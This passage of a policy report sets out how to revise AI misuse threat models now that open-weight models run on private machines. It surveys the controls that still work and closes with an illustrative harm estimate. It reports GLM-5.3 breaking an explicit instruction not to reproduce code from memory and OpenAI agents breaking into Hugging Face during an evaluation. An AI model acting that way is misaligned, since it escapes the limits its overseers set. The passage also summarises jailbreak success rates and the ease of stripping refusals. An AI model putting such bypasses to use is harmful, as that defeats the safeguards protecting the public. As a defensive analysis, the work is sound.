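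This trial is good evidence that a model from mid-2025 did not turn a typical beginner into a competent virologist. But the percentages represent only four successes in one group and five in the other, so the trial could easily have missed a real effect. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a lower success rate with AI) to 2.62.

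The trial is also weak evidence about K3.1 Pro or GLM-5.3, because both are considerably more capable than the models the novices used. It did not test people with some training, who may gain more from good advice because they already know how to carry it out. The trial gives assessors a reason to doubt that correct answers translate directly into laboratory success, but it does not measure what current downloadable models can do.

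There is even less public evidence of this kind for chemistry. Scores on chemistry questions don't measure how much a model helps someone obtain the materials, make a substance without getting hurt, or avoid attention, and it might help with some of these much more than others.

### What real attacks have been traced to

日本時事新聞 mentions reports of attackers who installed and used an open-weight model on hijacked cloud machines. The article does not name the model or the victims, or say how much the model contributed. This is weak evidence of damage, but it shows that at least some criminals have run a model themselves on stolen computing power.

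The better documented cases involve closed models. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Joshua Saxe, who writes about AI and security, cites two that Anthropic reported. In one, a criminal used Anthropic's Claude models to carry out much of a hacking campaign. The other was an espionage operation run largely by AI. Saxe expects semi-autonomous attacks like these to spread once people can run an adequate model privately.

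Anthropic could describe those attacks because the attackers were using its service. Nobody has equivalent records for a model on a private machine. Unless investigators find the weights on a seized or hijacked computer, or a suspect confesses, they have only the attack itself to examine. Malicious code rarely contains proof of which model wrote it, or whether a model wrote it. Cases involving closed models would therefore dominate the public record even if criminals used closed and self-run models equally, so the lack of confirmed attacks with self-run models is weak evidence that such attacks are rare.

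Open-weight models are not to blame for every large attack, and two major incidents this year are not evidence of what someone can do with downloaded weights. In July, OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation, so closed models were responsible for one of the year's most serious AI incidents. In late October, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, and the FBI blamed North Korea, as The Record reported in November. The attackers hijacked an AI tool, but the security executive Ori Segal told The Jerusalem Post that it was one of Binance's own.

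### Would an open Mythos have been a disaster?

In the autumn of 2026, Nathan Lambert argued that if Anthropic had accidentally released the weights of Claude Mythos in April, the world would have been "more or less fine". He expected more security incidents, but as an acceleration of existing trends rather than a sudden change. He cited GLM-5.3, which by his account had reached the level of Mythos and had been public for over a month with little apparent effect. Others had predicted that open-weight models would cripple digital infrastructure, and he wrote that this prediction was testable and looked set to fail.

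A wave of critical flaws was then disclosed in widely used software, including GitLab, a platform where companies store and manage their code. People in the industry called it "Black October". On 30 October, Lambert (2026) took back part of his claim in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, though he largely stood by it. He was nervous about the claim and noted that he was not a security expert. He no longer thought "fine" was the right word for an expensive and forced change in how the industry handles software. He also gave more credit to people in AI safety who had predicted a period of instability rather than a catastrophe.

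Critics told Lambert that nobody serious had forecast a true disaster. He answered with quotations from April. The podcast host Rob Wiblin had said that Mythos in the hands of criminals or hostile states "would be an actual disaster", and Anthropic had written that the consequences of such abilities spreading "could be severe". Lambert found the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz more reasonable. Mowshowitz had predicted "chaos", with attackers able to find unknown flaws in nearly all software. Lambert thought the chaos had so far affected only people who run large digital products, but he allowed that this could change.

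The October disclosures are weaker evidence against Lambert than they look. A disclosure means that somebody reported a flaw, and that person is often a defender. Defenders had been searching for flaws with the best closed models since April, so one would expect a surge in reports if they were doing their job. Lambert similarly sees the strain on emergency response teams as a sign that the system is working. But every published fix also gives attackers information they can use against anyone who hasn't installed it. The Firefox experiments give a rough idea of how much this helps attackers, so a month with many disclosures is dangerous even if defenders found every flaw.

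A bigger problem for Lambert's argument is that he used what happened after August to judge what would have happened in April. In those four months, defenders with early access to Mythos Preview found thousands of flaws. Developers had already begun to fix them by the time an attacker downloaded GLM-5.3 in September, but not when someone with Mythos's weights could have attacked in April. The restricted release, which Lambert thought mattered less than people claimed, may partly explain the calm he observed in September.

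A month or two is also too short a test. Criminals need time to learn a new tool, and victims often discover a break-in long after it happened. Attacks that use self-run models are also hard to attribute, so the falsifiable prediction Lambert describes may be difficult to check in practice.

He still has a point that his critics tend to overlook. An exploit is only one part of an attack. The Firefox exploit requires somebody to visit the attacker's page, and a file stolen from a visitor's computer is useless until the attacker does something with it. Saxe replies, in effect, that the criminal economy already supplies the other parts, with people who sell access to hacked networks and others who handle the payments. In his view, few of these businesses depend on any single task, and a private agent could help with many of them. It therefore seems more useful to ask how much a model would speed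 up an existing criminal group, which already has the other parts, and to worry less about an amateur who has none.

The evidence so far favours Lambert's description of the weeks after GLM-5.3's release as an "acceleration", but it does not support his claim about April. AISI's tests of K3.1 Pro suggest that downloadable models are still getting better at attacks.

### What defenders gain

Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate the July break-in at the company. According to Axios, safeguards had prevented US models from helping. Investigators ask a model to explain malicious code and reconstruct an attack, and these requests can look much like an attacker's. An open-weight model that readily helps criminals will therefore also help investigators.

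Developers of closed models have tried to solve this by giving registered organisations access to their strongest hacking models. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes such arrangements at OpenAI and Anthropic. They suit a bank with a security department, which can register in advance. A small company may not have registered before it discovers a break-in, and its investigators may not want to send confidential logs to an outside service. They can start at once with a downloaded model.

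Z.ai also gave defenders a short head start. It withheld GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while selected security partners worked with the model in controlled environments. That was enough time to find some flaws but hardly enough to fix them and get the fixes to users. After the two weeks, anyone could download the weights. By then, Anthropic's partners had had access to Mythos Preview for more than four months.

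Ament and colleagues do not take a position on whether open-weight models help attackers or defenders more overall. They list changes that software developers could make, such as keeping a security fix private until it is ready to ship and moving it more quickly from test versions to the public release. Their experiments also helped defenders directly, because Mozilla learned of a flaw it had not known about.

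Japan's AI Safety Institute suggests that companies use the tests to help decide which flaws to fix first. Security staff usually have more vulnerabilities than they can deal with, so they rank them by technical severity and by signs that attackers are already exploiting them. The institute would also consider evidence that a downloadable model has built a working exploit. Staff would first confirm which flaw the model actually used, then check whether their company runs the affected version and whether outsiders can reach it. The institute has not tested whether this leads to better decisions, and it warns against delaying a fix merely because a model failed to exploit the flaw.

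Defenders who use these models also take a risk, because they may give the model access to the systems they are trying to protect. Irregular explicitly told GLM-5.3 not to reproduce code from memory, but the model repeatedly did so and used the code to reach the right answers. Irregular advises organisations to test how reliably a model keeps to such limits before giving it more access, and to monitor its reasoning as well as its results.

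## Which safeguards and controls still work when the user owns the machine

Several parties have a chance to prevent misuse between the start of a model's training and its use in a crime. The table lists these control points in the order a model reaches them.

| Control point | Who acts | What it assumes about hardware | Does it hold on a private machine? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on training | Governments | Training takes a fleet | Only before the model exists |
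| Decision to publish | The developer, or a government that licenses releases | Nothing | Only before the release |
| Protection of closed weights | The developer and its hosting partners | Nothing, though expensive hardware used to deter thieves | Only until a thief has a copy |
| Download sites | Sites such as Hugging Face | Nothing | Not for existing copies |
| Sale and export of chips | Governments and sellers | Running the model takes chips that the rules cover | Hardly, since ordinary desktops fall outside the rules |
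| Checks on cloud customers | Rental companies | The user has to rent | No |
| Monitoring and bans | Developers and hosts | The model runs on someone else's machine | No |
| Trained refusals | The developer | Nothing, but the user must be unable to change the weights | No |
| Filtered training data | The developer | Putting the knowledge back takes more training than the user can manage | Partly |
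| Barriers outside AI | Software makers, DNA suppliers, police | Nothing | Yes |

### Limits on training

Training a frontier model still takes a fleet of machines, so governments can find the developers and impose conditions on them. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents, even if it publishes the weights.

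State AI laws in California, New York and Illinois mainly make developers disclose what they are doing, and they impose nothing on a person who downloads a model. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning. It requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires incident reports within 72 hours. It applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A similar law in Illinois will also require annual independent audits from 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster reported in July.

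The training-compute thresholds may also miss some of the most important models. If training takes six operations per active parameter for each token, Kimi K3 would pass the EU's threshold after about 16 trillion tokens and California's after about 160 trillion. Moonshot trained K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens, so K3 is probably close to the EU's threshold or above it. GLM-5.3 has 40 billion active parameters and would need about 42 trillion tokens to reach the EU's threshold. The European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, but only after someone notices what the model can do.

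KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026), a German report on the release, points out that the model has the same base as GLM-5.2 and that the whole improvement, including its hacking ability, came from further training. A regulator who examined only the base model would have missed this improvement.

The US government has also tried to slow followers by threatening companies that distil American models. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that in July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table", along with the Entity List, which restricts exports to listed companies. But Dean Ball of OpenAI doubted that distillation could explain K3's performance, and Lambert thinks it is becoming less important as training methods change. If they are right, stopping distillation would lengthen the capability lag only somewhat. Listing a company would not affect copies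 of its models that people already have.

### Z.ai's two-week delay

Unless someone steals the weights, the developer's decision to publish them is the last chance to keep a model off private machines. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights until 28 August because of the model's hacking ability. A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, said that to their knowledge no Chinese lab had previously given safety as the public reason for such a delay, according to *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026). Customers could already use GLM-5.3 through Z.ai's own service, so it was in effect a closed model for two weeks.

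Z.ai says it spent the delay on additional safety evaluation, according to 凤凰网's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026). It also offered to have a GLM model scan open-source projects for flaws. Axios reports Z.ai's claim that its models had found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them serious. Z.ai published that figure, which covers its GLM models in general, on the day the delay began, so it doesn't include flaws found during the delay.

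GLM-5.3's developer told Baptista and Chen, who covered the launch for Reuters, that it had added systems to screen risky requests, systems to monitor the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. Only the training comes with the weights. The screening and monitoring systems are separate software around the model, so someone running it at home can leave them out.

The training does not seem to have made much difference either. A month after the release, Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests, using simple techniques that failed against the safeguarded Claude models. They work for a competitor, and they compared a bare model with a service that has extra layers of protection, but the comparison still fairly reflects what an attacker faces with each.

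KIberblick concluded that outsiders cannot judge what the two-week delay achieved. The available evidence suggests that it gave defenders a little more time and hardly hindered private users. It added about a tenth to the lag in hacking ability that AISI had measured for GLM-5.2. A browser that updates weekly can ship two rounds of fixes in that time, but the delay doesn't help a hospital that updates its software once a year.

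Another control is in Z.ai's licence, which requires any company with more than $10 billion in annual revenue to pass a Z.ai security check before selling access to GLM-5.3. The clause applies to hyperscalers, which already have staff to deal with abuse, and exempts the smaller hosts that an attacker might prefer. It also doesn't cover the smaller GLM-5.3 Flash, whose weights Z.ai released in the same week.

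### Can governments control publication?

The United States has no general licence requirement for publishing weights. A rule from January 2025 put export controls on the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, but it excluded open-weight models, as the law firm King & Spalding explained. The Trump administration chose not to enforce the rule.

Anthropic has since proposed mandatory safety testing for sufficiently powerful models, open or closed. The law firm Mishcon de Reya (2026) finds Anthropic's concerns about hacking credible but objects that restrictions may favour large AI companies and will not stop sophisticated actors. Tech Policy Press opposes a ban on open-weight models but argues that their developers should have to reduce foreseeable risks, as other developers do. Any licensing scheme might also face a constitutional challenge. In *A First Amendment Approach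 to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) says it is unclear whether weights count as speech and recommends building free-speech protections into the scheme either way.

An American licence would do little about Chinese developers, who have released most of the strongest open-weight models. In July, Uren reported that Beijing was considering its own controls and suspected that the run of powerful open releases was ending. On 16 October, China's commerce ministry published draft controls on exports of 23 AI technologies. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers deploying a restricted model overseas but not foreigners' use of one through a website, app or programming interface. It exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and offers simplified licensing for other open-source exports. The newsletter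 ChinaTalk reported in October that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until the final list takes effect.

The draft therefore does not affect K3 or GLM-5.3. Its effect on later models depends on how readily the ministry grants the simplified licences. If the ministry began refusing them, one government could stop most of the largest releases, which would be a far stronger control than any Washington could impose on those models. There is no sign of refusals so far, and Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro less than three weeks after the draft came out.

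### Protecting closed weights from theft

A thief can now use stolen weights without a fleet of servers or a buyer who has one. If the leading closed models are as large as Lambert guessed and stored as compactly as K3, each would take up 1.7 to 2.8 TB. One or two servers with eight B300s each could hold that much, and four large Macs could hold the smallest of these models. A criminal group could therefore use stolen weights itself, and an insider could sell them to many more people.

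Theft also removes every restriction the developer placed on access. If someone had stolen Claude Mythos Preview in April, they would have had a model without Anthropic's monitoring, and Anthropic could not have cut off their access by closing an account.

A thief would still face some difficulties that a downloader does not. Moonshot published a description of K3, and the developers of vLLM and SGLang then made it run well on common hardware. Nobody would openly do this for a stolen model. Its design might be secret, and its software might suit only the developer's own chips. A thief who took the weights without the software would have to reconstruct the software. A state could probably do this, but a small gang might not be able to.

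The short capability lag between closed and open-weight models also reduces what criminals gain from stealing weights. If an open-weight model will match a closed one's hacking ability in four to seven months, a thief has an advantage only until then. That may be enough for someone who wants to exploit flaws before defenders find them, but other criminals may prefer to wait for a model they can download. A state could benefit for longer by using stolen weights to improve its own models.

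Cheap hardware therefore makes security at the developer more important, because a lack of computing power no longer stops a thief from using stolen weights. RAND's report on securing weights describes five levels of protection, the highest of which is meant to withstand the most capable states. Developers can also limit how fast data leaves the systems that hold the weights, which slows theft whatever hardware the thief has. Anthropic said in 2025 that it had begun to do this. At ten megabits per second, a file of K3's size takes about two weeks to copy. The same model stored at 16 bits per weight would take more than seven weeks, so compressing a model to save memory also shortens the time a thief needs.

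### Download sites

A site like Hugging Face can refuse to host a model or remove it later, but this works best before anyone has downloaded it. Unsloth began offering compressed versions of GLM-5.3 on the day Z.ai published it, so at least two organisations were distributing the model from the start. KIberblick lists compressed versions ranging from 217 to 801 GB.

A takedown would still stop some casual users, who might not look beyond the best-known site. It would also make copies harder to trust, because a file from an unknown source might be incomplete or altered. A careful attacker can avoid both problems by saving important models as they come out, which takes only disk space.

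### Chips and rented servers

Joe Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control once weights are public and that export controls can still work after release, "but only at the right chokepoints." Hardware is an obvious candidate for such a chokepoint.

US chip export rules were written with large-scale computing in mind and are based mostly on arithmetic speed. A chip's score is its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. For chips not sold for datacentres, the controls start at a score of 4,800. At 16 bits, a B300 scores about 36,000, while the M3 Ultra in Apple's older Mac Studios scores about 400. A desktop computer with enough memory and bandwidth can therefore run one copy of a model well while scoring far below the threshold. The controls also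 don't restrict buyers in countries to which sellers can ship freely.

Chip controls can still affect which models exist. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) accepts that they limit the computing power available to Chinese companies, but notes that they did not stop DeepSeek from developing competitive open-weight models. A piece in Lawfare goes further and calls it a fallacy that denying technology to rivals keeps the United States ahead. The short lag is some evidence for this, but nobody knows how long it would have been without the controls. An assessor can reasonably expect chip controls to slow the training of new models, but should not count on them to stop anyone from running a model that is already available.

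The US Commerce Department has long held, in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that remote access to cloud software is not an export if the customer does not receive the technology or source code. On that view, a foreign customer can rent a chip that no company could legally ship to him, though separate rules cover some military uses. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would let the department regulate remote access to controlled items. Congress had not passed it by the end of June.

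Rental companies could also check their customers more carefully. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would make American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report large training runs. Those runs use many servers, so someone who rents one server for an evening to run K3 would not trigger the reporting requirement. Someone using a stolen account would also pass the identity check under the victim's name.

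An identity check would help investigators after an attack and might deter people who expect to be investigated. But when users run the model on their own machines, there is no provider to check their identity.

### Monitoring, bans and the June directive

A company that runs the model itself can do much more to prevent misuse. For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic combined safeguards with monitoring and kept customers' data for 30 days to study attempts to get past those safeguards. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic says it does not believe any provider can make a model perfectly resistant to such attempts. It aims to make successful methods narrow or expensive, then detect and stop the attacks that get through. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that firms providing access to models are often in the best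 position to act on misuse.

A government can restrict access to a hosted model through the company that runs it. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including its own foreign employees in the United States. The government had apparently learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic could not check users' nationalities in real time, so it cut off every customer.

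The department exempted some trusted partners from the rule for Mythos 5 on 26 June. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). By then Anthropic had agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*.

The directive's legal basis is uncertain. It treated access to a hosted model as an export, contrary to the department's earlier opinions, and it applied to foreigners everywhere, although one of the provisions it relied on concerns military intelligence in particular countries. Mayer Brown calls this unprecedented. A customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing in part that the department had exceeded its authority. If the courts accept the department's reading, the department could in principle restrict foreigners' access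 to any model hosted by an American company.

Cody (2026) argues in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* that the restriction was difficult to sustain while comparable abilities were available elsewhere. In June this was only partly true of open-weight models. Anthropic's example of a comparable model, GPT-5.5, is closed. Z.ai published GLM-5.2 four days after the directive, but CAISI found it much weaker than GPT-5.5 at writing exploits. Cody's argument became stronger in November, when anyone could download K3.1 Pro, which did about as well as Mythos 5 in AISI's tests. Because people can run their own copies of K3.1 Pro, a government letter can't switch it off for everyone.

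KIberblick doubts that private use matters so much, since anyone who can afford a machine for GLM-5.3 could also have paid $20 for access to a closed model. The cost comparison is right, but a closed model's provider can see a user's requests and close the account, while a model run locally has no built-in monitoring, as The Counterfactual's *The Open-Weight Problem* notes.

The Internet Watch Foundation, which tracks child sexual abuse images online, has observed that offenders prefer open models for generating such images because they can use them offline, with little chance of detection. Stephen Casper cites this observation in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, a talk for the research organisation FAR.AI. Image generators have run on home computers for years, so this harm has a longer record than hacking with large language models. That record suggests that offenders will move to private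 machines when the models on them are good enough.

### Refusals and safeguards meant to last

Anyone who holds a model's weights can cheaply remove its refusals. An assessor should not count on refusals to stop a determined user of a private machine, though they may still deter a casual one. Models often refuse little to begin with, as CAISI and its British counterpart found with K3.

Some researchers have tried to train refusals that resist later changes to the model. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), Tamirisa and colleagues simulated attempts to remove the safeguards during training and rewarded the model for staying safe afterwards. Their safeguards survived many of the attacks they tried. But *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi and colleagues, 2024) showed that small changes to an attack could make such protections fail. A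 developer can test only some of the possible changes, and an attacker can keep trying others indefinitely.

Keeping the dangerous knowledge out of the model during training is more promising. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch after filtering out documents related to biological threats. The filtered models knew much less about the subject but did as well as unfiltered ones on unrelated tests. They also resisted attempts to restore the knowledge through as many as 10,000 training steps on 300 million tokens of relevant text. By the paper's measure, this was more than ten times the resistance of earlier methods that modify a finished model.

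Filtering dangerous material out of the training data works better than training a model to refuse, because a model that refuses still has the knowledge. To restore knowledge that was filtered out, a user has to find the right material and train the model on it. This safeguard, unlike most of the others, is therefore harder to undo for users with less computing power and expertise.

Filtering dangerous information out of a model's training data has limits. O'Brien and colleagues found that a filtered model could still use such information when it was given in the prompt, for example through a search tool. They tested small models, and a much larger one might work out some of the missing facts from the ordinary science it has learned. They also attacked the models with further training, but a well-funded group could do more of it than they did. Filtering also doesn't protect models that developers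 have already released without it.

Filtering would probably be much less useful against hacking. A model that writes and repairs complex software has to understand how software fails, so the harmful material is hard to separate from the useful. GLM-5.3 also became better at exploits by practising in simulated environments, and filtering text would not have prevented that. A developer could leave out this practice, but Z.ai included it because it wanted a model that helps defenders find flaws.

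### Barriers outside AI

The remaining controls work regardless of who runs the model or on what hardware. Patching a flaw stops an attacker with a fleet of machines as well as one with four Macs from exploiting it. But a patch protects a company only after someone there installs it, and the number of flaws makes this a lot of work. Uren reports that in July the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs most servers, disclosed 442 flaws in three days. AI tools probably found many of them.

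Many break-ins do not need an unpatched flaw. Scattered Spider, a loose group of young hackers, often phoned a company's IT support desk and talked the staff into resetting a login. US prosecutors attribute over 100 intrusions and more than $100 million in ransom payments to the group. A support desk that properly verifies callers blocks this method however good the attacker's language model is. In another case Uren describes, a hacker entered Romania's land registry with valid credentials and wiped its database and backups after a failed extortion attempt. Offline backups would have limited the damage. Uren mentions no use of AI in either case, but the same precautions would work if the attackers had used it.

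Police can also act without access to the model. In July, two members of Scattered Spider were each sentenced to five and a half years in prison for attacking London's transport authority. But police arrested them long after the attack, and a group protected by a hostile government may never face arrest.

DNA suppliers are another barrier to biological misuse. Many companies that make DNA to order check who is asking and compare each request with a list of dangerous sequences. This screening works the same way whether the customer used a hosted model or one at home, but it needs regular updates as AI improves. In 2025, researchers led by Microsoft reported in *Science* that AI protein-design tools could disguise some dangerous proteins from screening software. They worked with the software's makers on an update that caught most of the disguised versions. The main weakness of screening is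 that many countries leave it voluntary.

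## How to rewrite the threat model, with a worked example

Revising an old assessment starts with finding the conclusions that depend on the hardware assumption. The assumption supports conclusions about monitoring, costs and the number of possible attackers, sometimes with no mention of chips, so an assessor can rarely remove it by deleting one sentence.

### Finding the sentences to change

A simple test is to imagine a stranger who has the weights and a machine at home that can run them. Any sentence in the threat model that would be false in that case depends on who owns the hardware. The old sentences in this table are invented but typical.

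| Old sentence | Problem | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| "Only a large company could run a model of this size." | One copy needs one server or a few desktops | Name the cheapest machine that runs the model, and its speed |
| "The provider would notice and close the account." | A private machine has no provider | Estimate how many of the actors would use a host |
| "Attackers could not afford enough attempts." | Nobody counted the tokens | Give the number of attempts per month on each machine |
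| "The developer can withdraw the model if problems appear." | Existing copies keep working | Delete it for open-weight models |
| "Training such a model takes a fleet." | None | Keep it, for actors who would have to train a model |

Recent work still makes this assumption. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) argues that serving and fine-tuning the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing and expertise, so the risk at the frontier "is concentrated among well-resourced actors". The consultancy Concordia AI wrote this guide with Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.3. The argument is fair for serving many users, and fine-tuning a model of K3's size is hard. But someone can run GLM-5.3 just for themselves on one $22,299 Mac, and the guide itself lists offline use on local machines among the benefits of open weights.

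A rewritten threat model can also overcorrect by assuming that misuse can no longer be detected. Many people will still use hosted models, where the provider can look for misuse, and DNA suppliers can still notice suspicious orders. The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* describes the detection of weapons-related misuse as having "gone out the window" because frontier models no longer need a link to massive datacentres, but that is true only of detection by the model's provider when people run their own copies.

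### Five entries for each actor

The threat model should replace the yes-or-no question "Can this actor run the model?" with five entries: the actor's access to the weights, the speed at which they can run the model, the model's ability at that speed, the safeguards that remain, and the barriers outside AI.

The assessor has to describe the actor first. Zhang (2026) found in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that developers often leave their assumptions about attackers implicit or state them inconsistently. He proposes six attributes: technical skill, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Older assessments tended to cover infrastructure but omit time, although a patient attacker can make up for a slow machine. Zhang also wants evaluators to write the profile down before they run any tests, as medical researchers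 register their analysis before a trial, so that they can't later choose an attacker who makes the result look reassuring.

Here are the entries for GLM-5.3 and three actors.

| Entry | Novice with a gaming PC and 256 GB of RAM | Small criminal group with one rented server | State team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to weights | Download | Download | Download, plus its own or stolen models |
| Speed | Perhaps 2 tokens per second | Over 100 for one user, more in total for many | Little faster per conversation, but thousands of copies |
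| Ability at that speed | Unknown, because the model has to be heavily compressed | As in published tests | As in published tests, or better |
| Safeguards that remain | Refusals, which others have probably removed already | The rental company knows the customer | None that matter |
| Barriers outside AI | Little skill, no accomplices, no way to collect money | Patches, staff time, police | Well-defended targets, fear of retaliation |

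The entry for ability takes the most work. In the Japanese AI Safety Institute's tests, 41 attempts to build an exploit cost $679, or about 50 million tokens per attempt at its token prices. If those tokens divide between reading and writing as they seem to in AISI's simulated attacks, the gaming PC would write half a million tokens per attempt and read about 5 million that were not in its cache. Writing at 2 tokens per second would take 2.9 days, and reading at 50 per second would take another 1.1, so the novice could make about 90 attempts a year if the computer did nothing else. The rented server could make about 2,000 in a month.

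A novice might also get around the PC's limits. Saxe expects criminals to start selling access to open-weight models they host themselves, as they already sell malware and stolen passwords. A customer would get the full model at server speed for a small fee. The host could still read the customer's conversations with the model, but would be unlikely to report them to the police.

### The baseline

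Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds beyond what people could do without it, so it depends on the baseline the assessor uses. For a release decision, the baseline should be the best model that each actor can already run. The day before GLM-5.3's weights came out, the criminal group's baseline was GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3, while a state might have had a better model of its own.

The baseline should also include closed models wherever their safeguards fail. According to *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026), the US Government Accountability Office reported on 18 November that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok had all produced viable plans for terrorist attacks when its investigators prompted them. If a closed chatbot already gives an answer, a downloadable model that gives the same answer offers the user more privacy but no new information.

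A baseline that moves with each new model can hide a large total increase in risk. Suppose that each of ten successive models raises an attacker's chance of success by 10% over the previous one. Every developer can truthfully report a small marginal risk, yet the chance has grown 2.6-fold (1.1¹⁰). An assessor should therefore also measure risk against a fixed baseline with little or no AI, which a government needs to plan its defences. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) uses a baseline of this kind. A developer still needs the moving baseline when deciding whether to publish a model.

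### Lead time and triggers

When only closed models have an ability so far, the assessment needs to estimate when open models will have it, instead of giving a yes or no. The estimate is the closed model's release date plus the current lag. For October's best closed models, this gives February to May 2027, so in early December defenders have two to five months left. An assessor should compare that with the time each defence takes.

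An assessment written this way goes out of date quickly. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends that triggers for revising a forecast be "concrete and tied to observable indicators". For misuse of downloadable models, reasonable triggers would be:

- an open-weight model completes a simulated attack that none had completed before
- someone shows that a compressed version can still do the harmful task on a cheaper machine
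- the price of the cheapest suitable machine halves, or new software doubles its speed
- a closed model makes a sudden jump, which starts a new lead time
- a thief takes a closed model's weights, or criminals begin to sell access to a model they host
- investigators trace a serious attack to a model that the attacker ran privately

Tse and colleagues argue that developers of open-weight models should set more cautious triggers for pre-release evaluation than other developers do. A closed-model developer that misses something can still add monitoring later.

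### The estimate as a product

With the entries filled in, the assessor can estimate the expected harm per year:

actors with intent × share with access × attempts each can afford × success per attempt × harm per success

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* multiplies nearly the same factors but has no separate term for access. Adding one here is useful because the hardware assumption affects the result mainly through access. An assessor who believes that only hyperscalers can run the model will set the share with access to zero for everyone else, which makes the product zero too.

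The number of attempts depends on whichever resource runs out first, and that is often something other than computing power. The criminal group could try to build 2,000 exploits in a month, but it may have enough people to go after only 40 victims a year.

An assessor also should not enter 0% for any of the last three factors just because a model never succeeded in a test. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe." For example, GLM-5.2 achieved arbitrary code execution on none of the 41 flaws in the Japanese institute's test, but that result is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 7%.

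### Worked example: building exploits

Suppose that attackers use GLM-5.3 to build exploits for known flaws and then break into organisations that have not patched them. Only the 12% in the table was measured, by Fasano and colleagues, who got 50 working exploits from 410 attempts. The other inputs are invented for illustration, so nobody should quote the results as estimates of real damage.

| | Novices | Criminal groups | State teams |
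|---|---|---|---|
| Actors with intent | 10,000 | 200 | 20 |
| Share with access, old assessment | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Share with access, revised | 2% | 50% | 100% |
| Victims each can try per year | 10 | 40 | 100 |
| Chance of building a working exploit with GLM-5.3 | 5% | 12% | 12% |
| The same, with the best model already available | 1% | 2% | 12% |
| Chance that a working exploit leads to damage | 2% | 10% | 50% |
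| Harm per success | $20,000 | $1 million | $5 million |
| **Yearly harm with GLM-5.3, old assessment** | $0 | $0 | $600 million |
| **Yearly harm with GLM-5.3, revised** | $40,000 | $48 million | $600 million |
| **Yearly harm with the best model already available** | $8,000 | $8 million | $600 million |
| **Added by the release** | $32,000 | $40 million | $0 |

For the criminal groups, 200 × 50% × 40 gives 4,000 attempts. Of these, 12% produce a working exploit, and 10% of those exploits lead to damage, so 48 attempts succeed, each causing $1 million in damage. With the older model, eight attempts would succeed.

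The old assessment would have found that releasing GLM-5.3 added no harm, because it counted only states, and the states in this example already had an equally good model. Without the hardware assumption, states still cause most of the harm, but nearly all of the added harm comes from criminal groups. Novices contribute almost nothing, even though there are 50 times as many. A state with plenty of computers but no strong model of its own would also gain from the release, so its added harm would not be zero.

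To find out which input moves the result most, an assessor can vary one at a time. These ranges are also illustrations.

| Input for criminal groups | Range | Added harm per year |
|---|---|---|
| Actors with intent | 100 to 400 | $20 million to $80 million |
| Share with access | 30% to 80% | $24 million to $64 million |
| Victims each can try | 20 to 80 | $20 million to $80 million |
| Chance of building an exploit with GLM-5.3 | 7% to 22% | $20 million to $80 million |
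| Chance that an exploit leads to damage | 2% to 50% | $8 million to $200 million |
| Harm per success | $330,000 to $3 million | $13 million to $120 million |

The chance that a working exploit leads to damage matters most. Benchmarks provide the least evidence about this input because it depends on whether the victim has patched the flaw, whether anyone notices the intruder, and whether the group can turn a break-in into money. Lambert made a similar point about the Firefox exploit. Once the share with access is above zero, its exact value matters less than any other input in the table. An assessor who has established that ordinary criminals can run the model should therefore probably study the victims rather than keep refining the hardware estimate.

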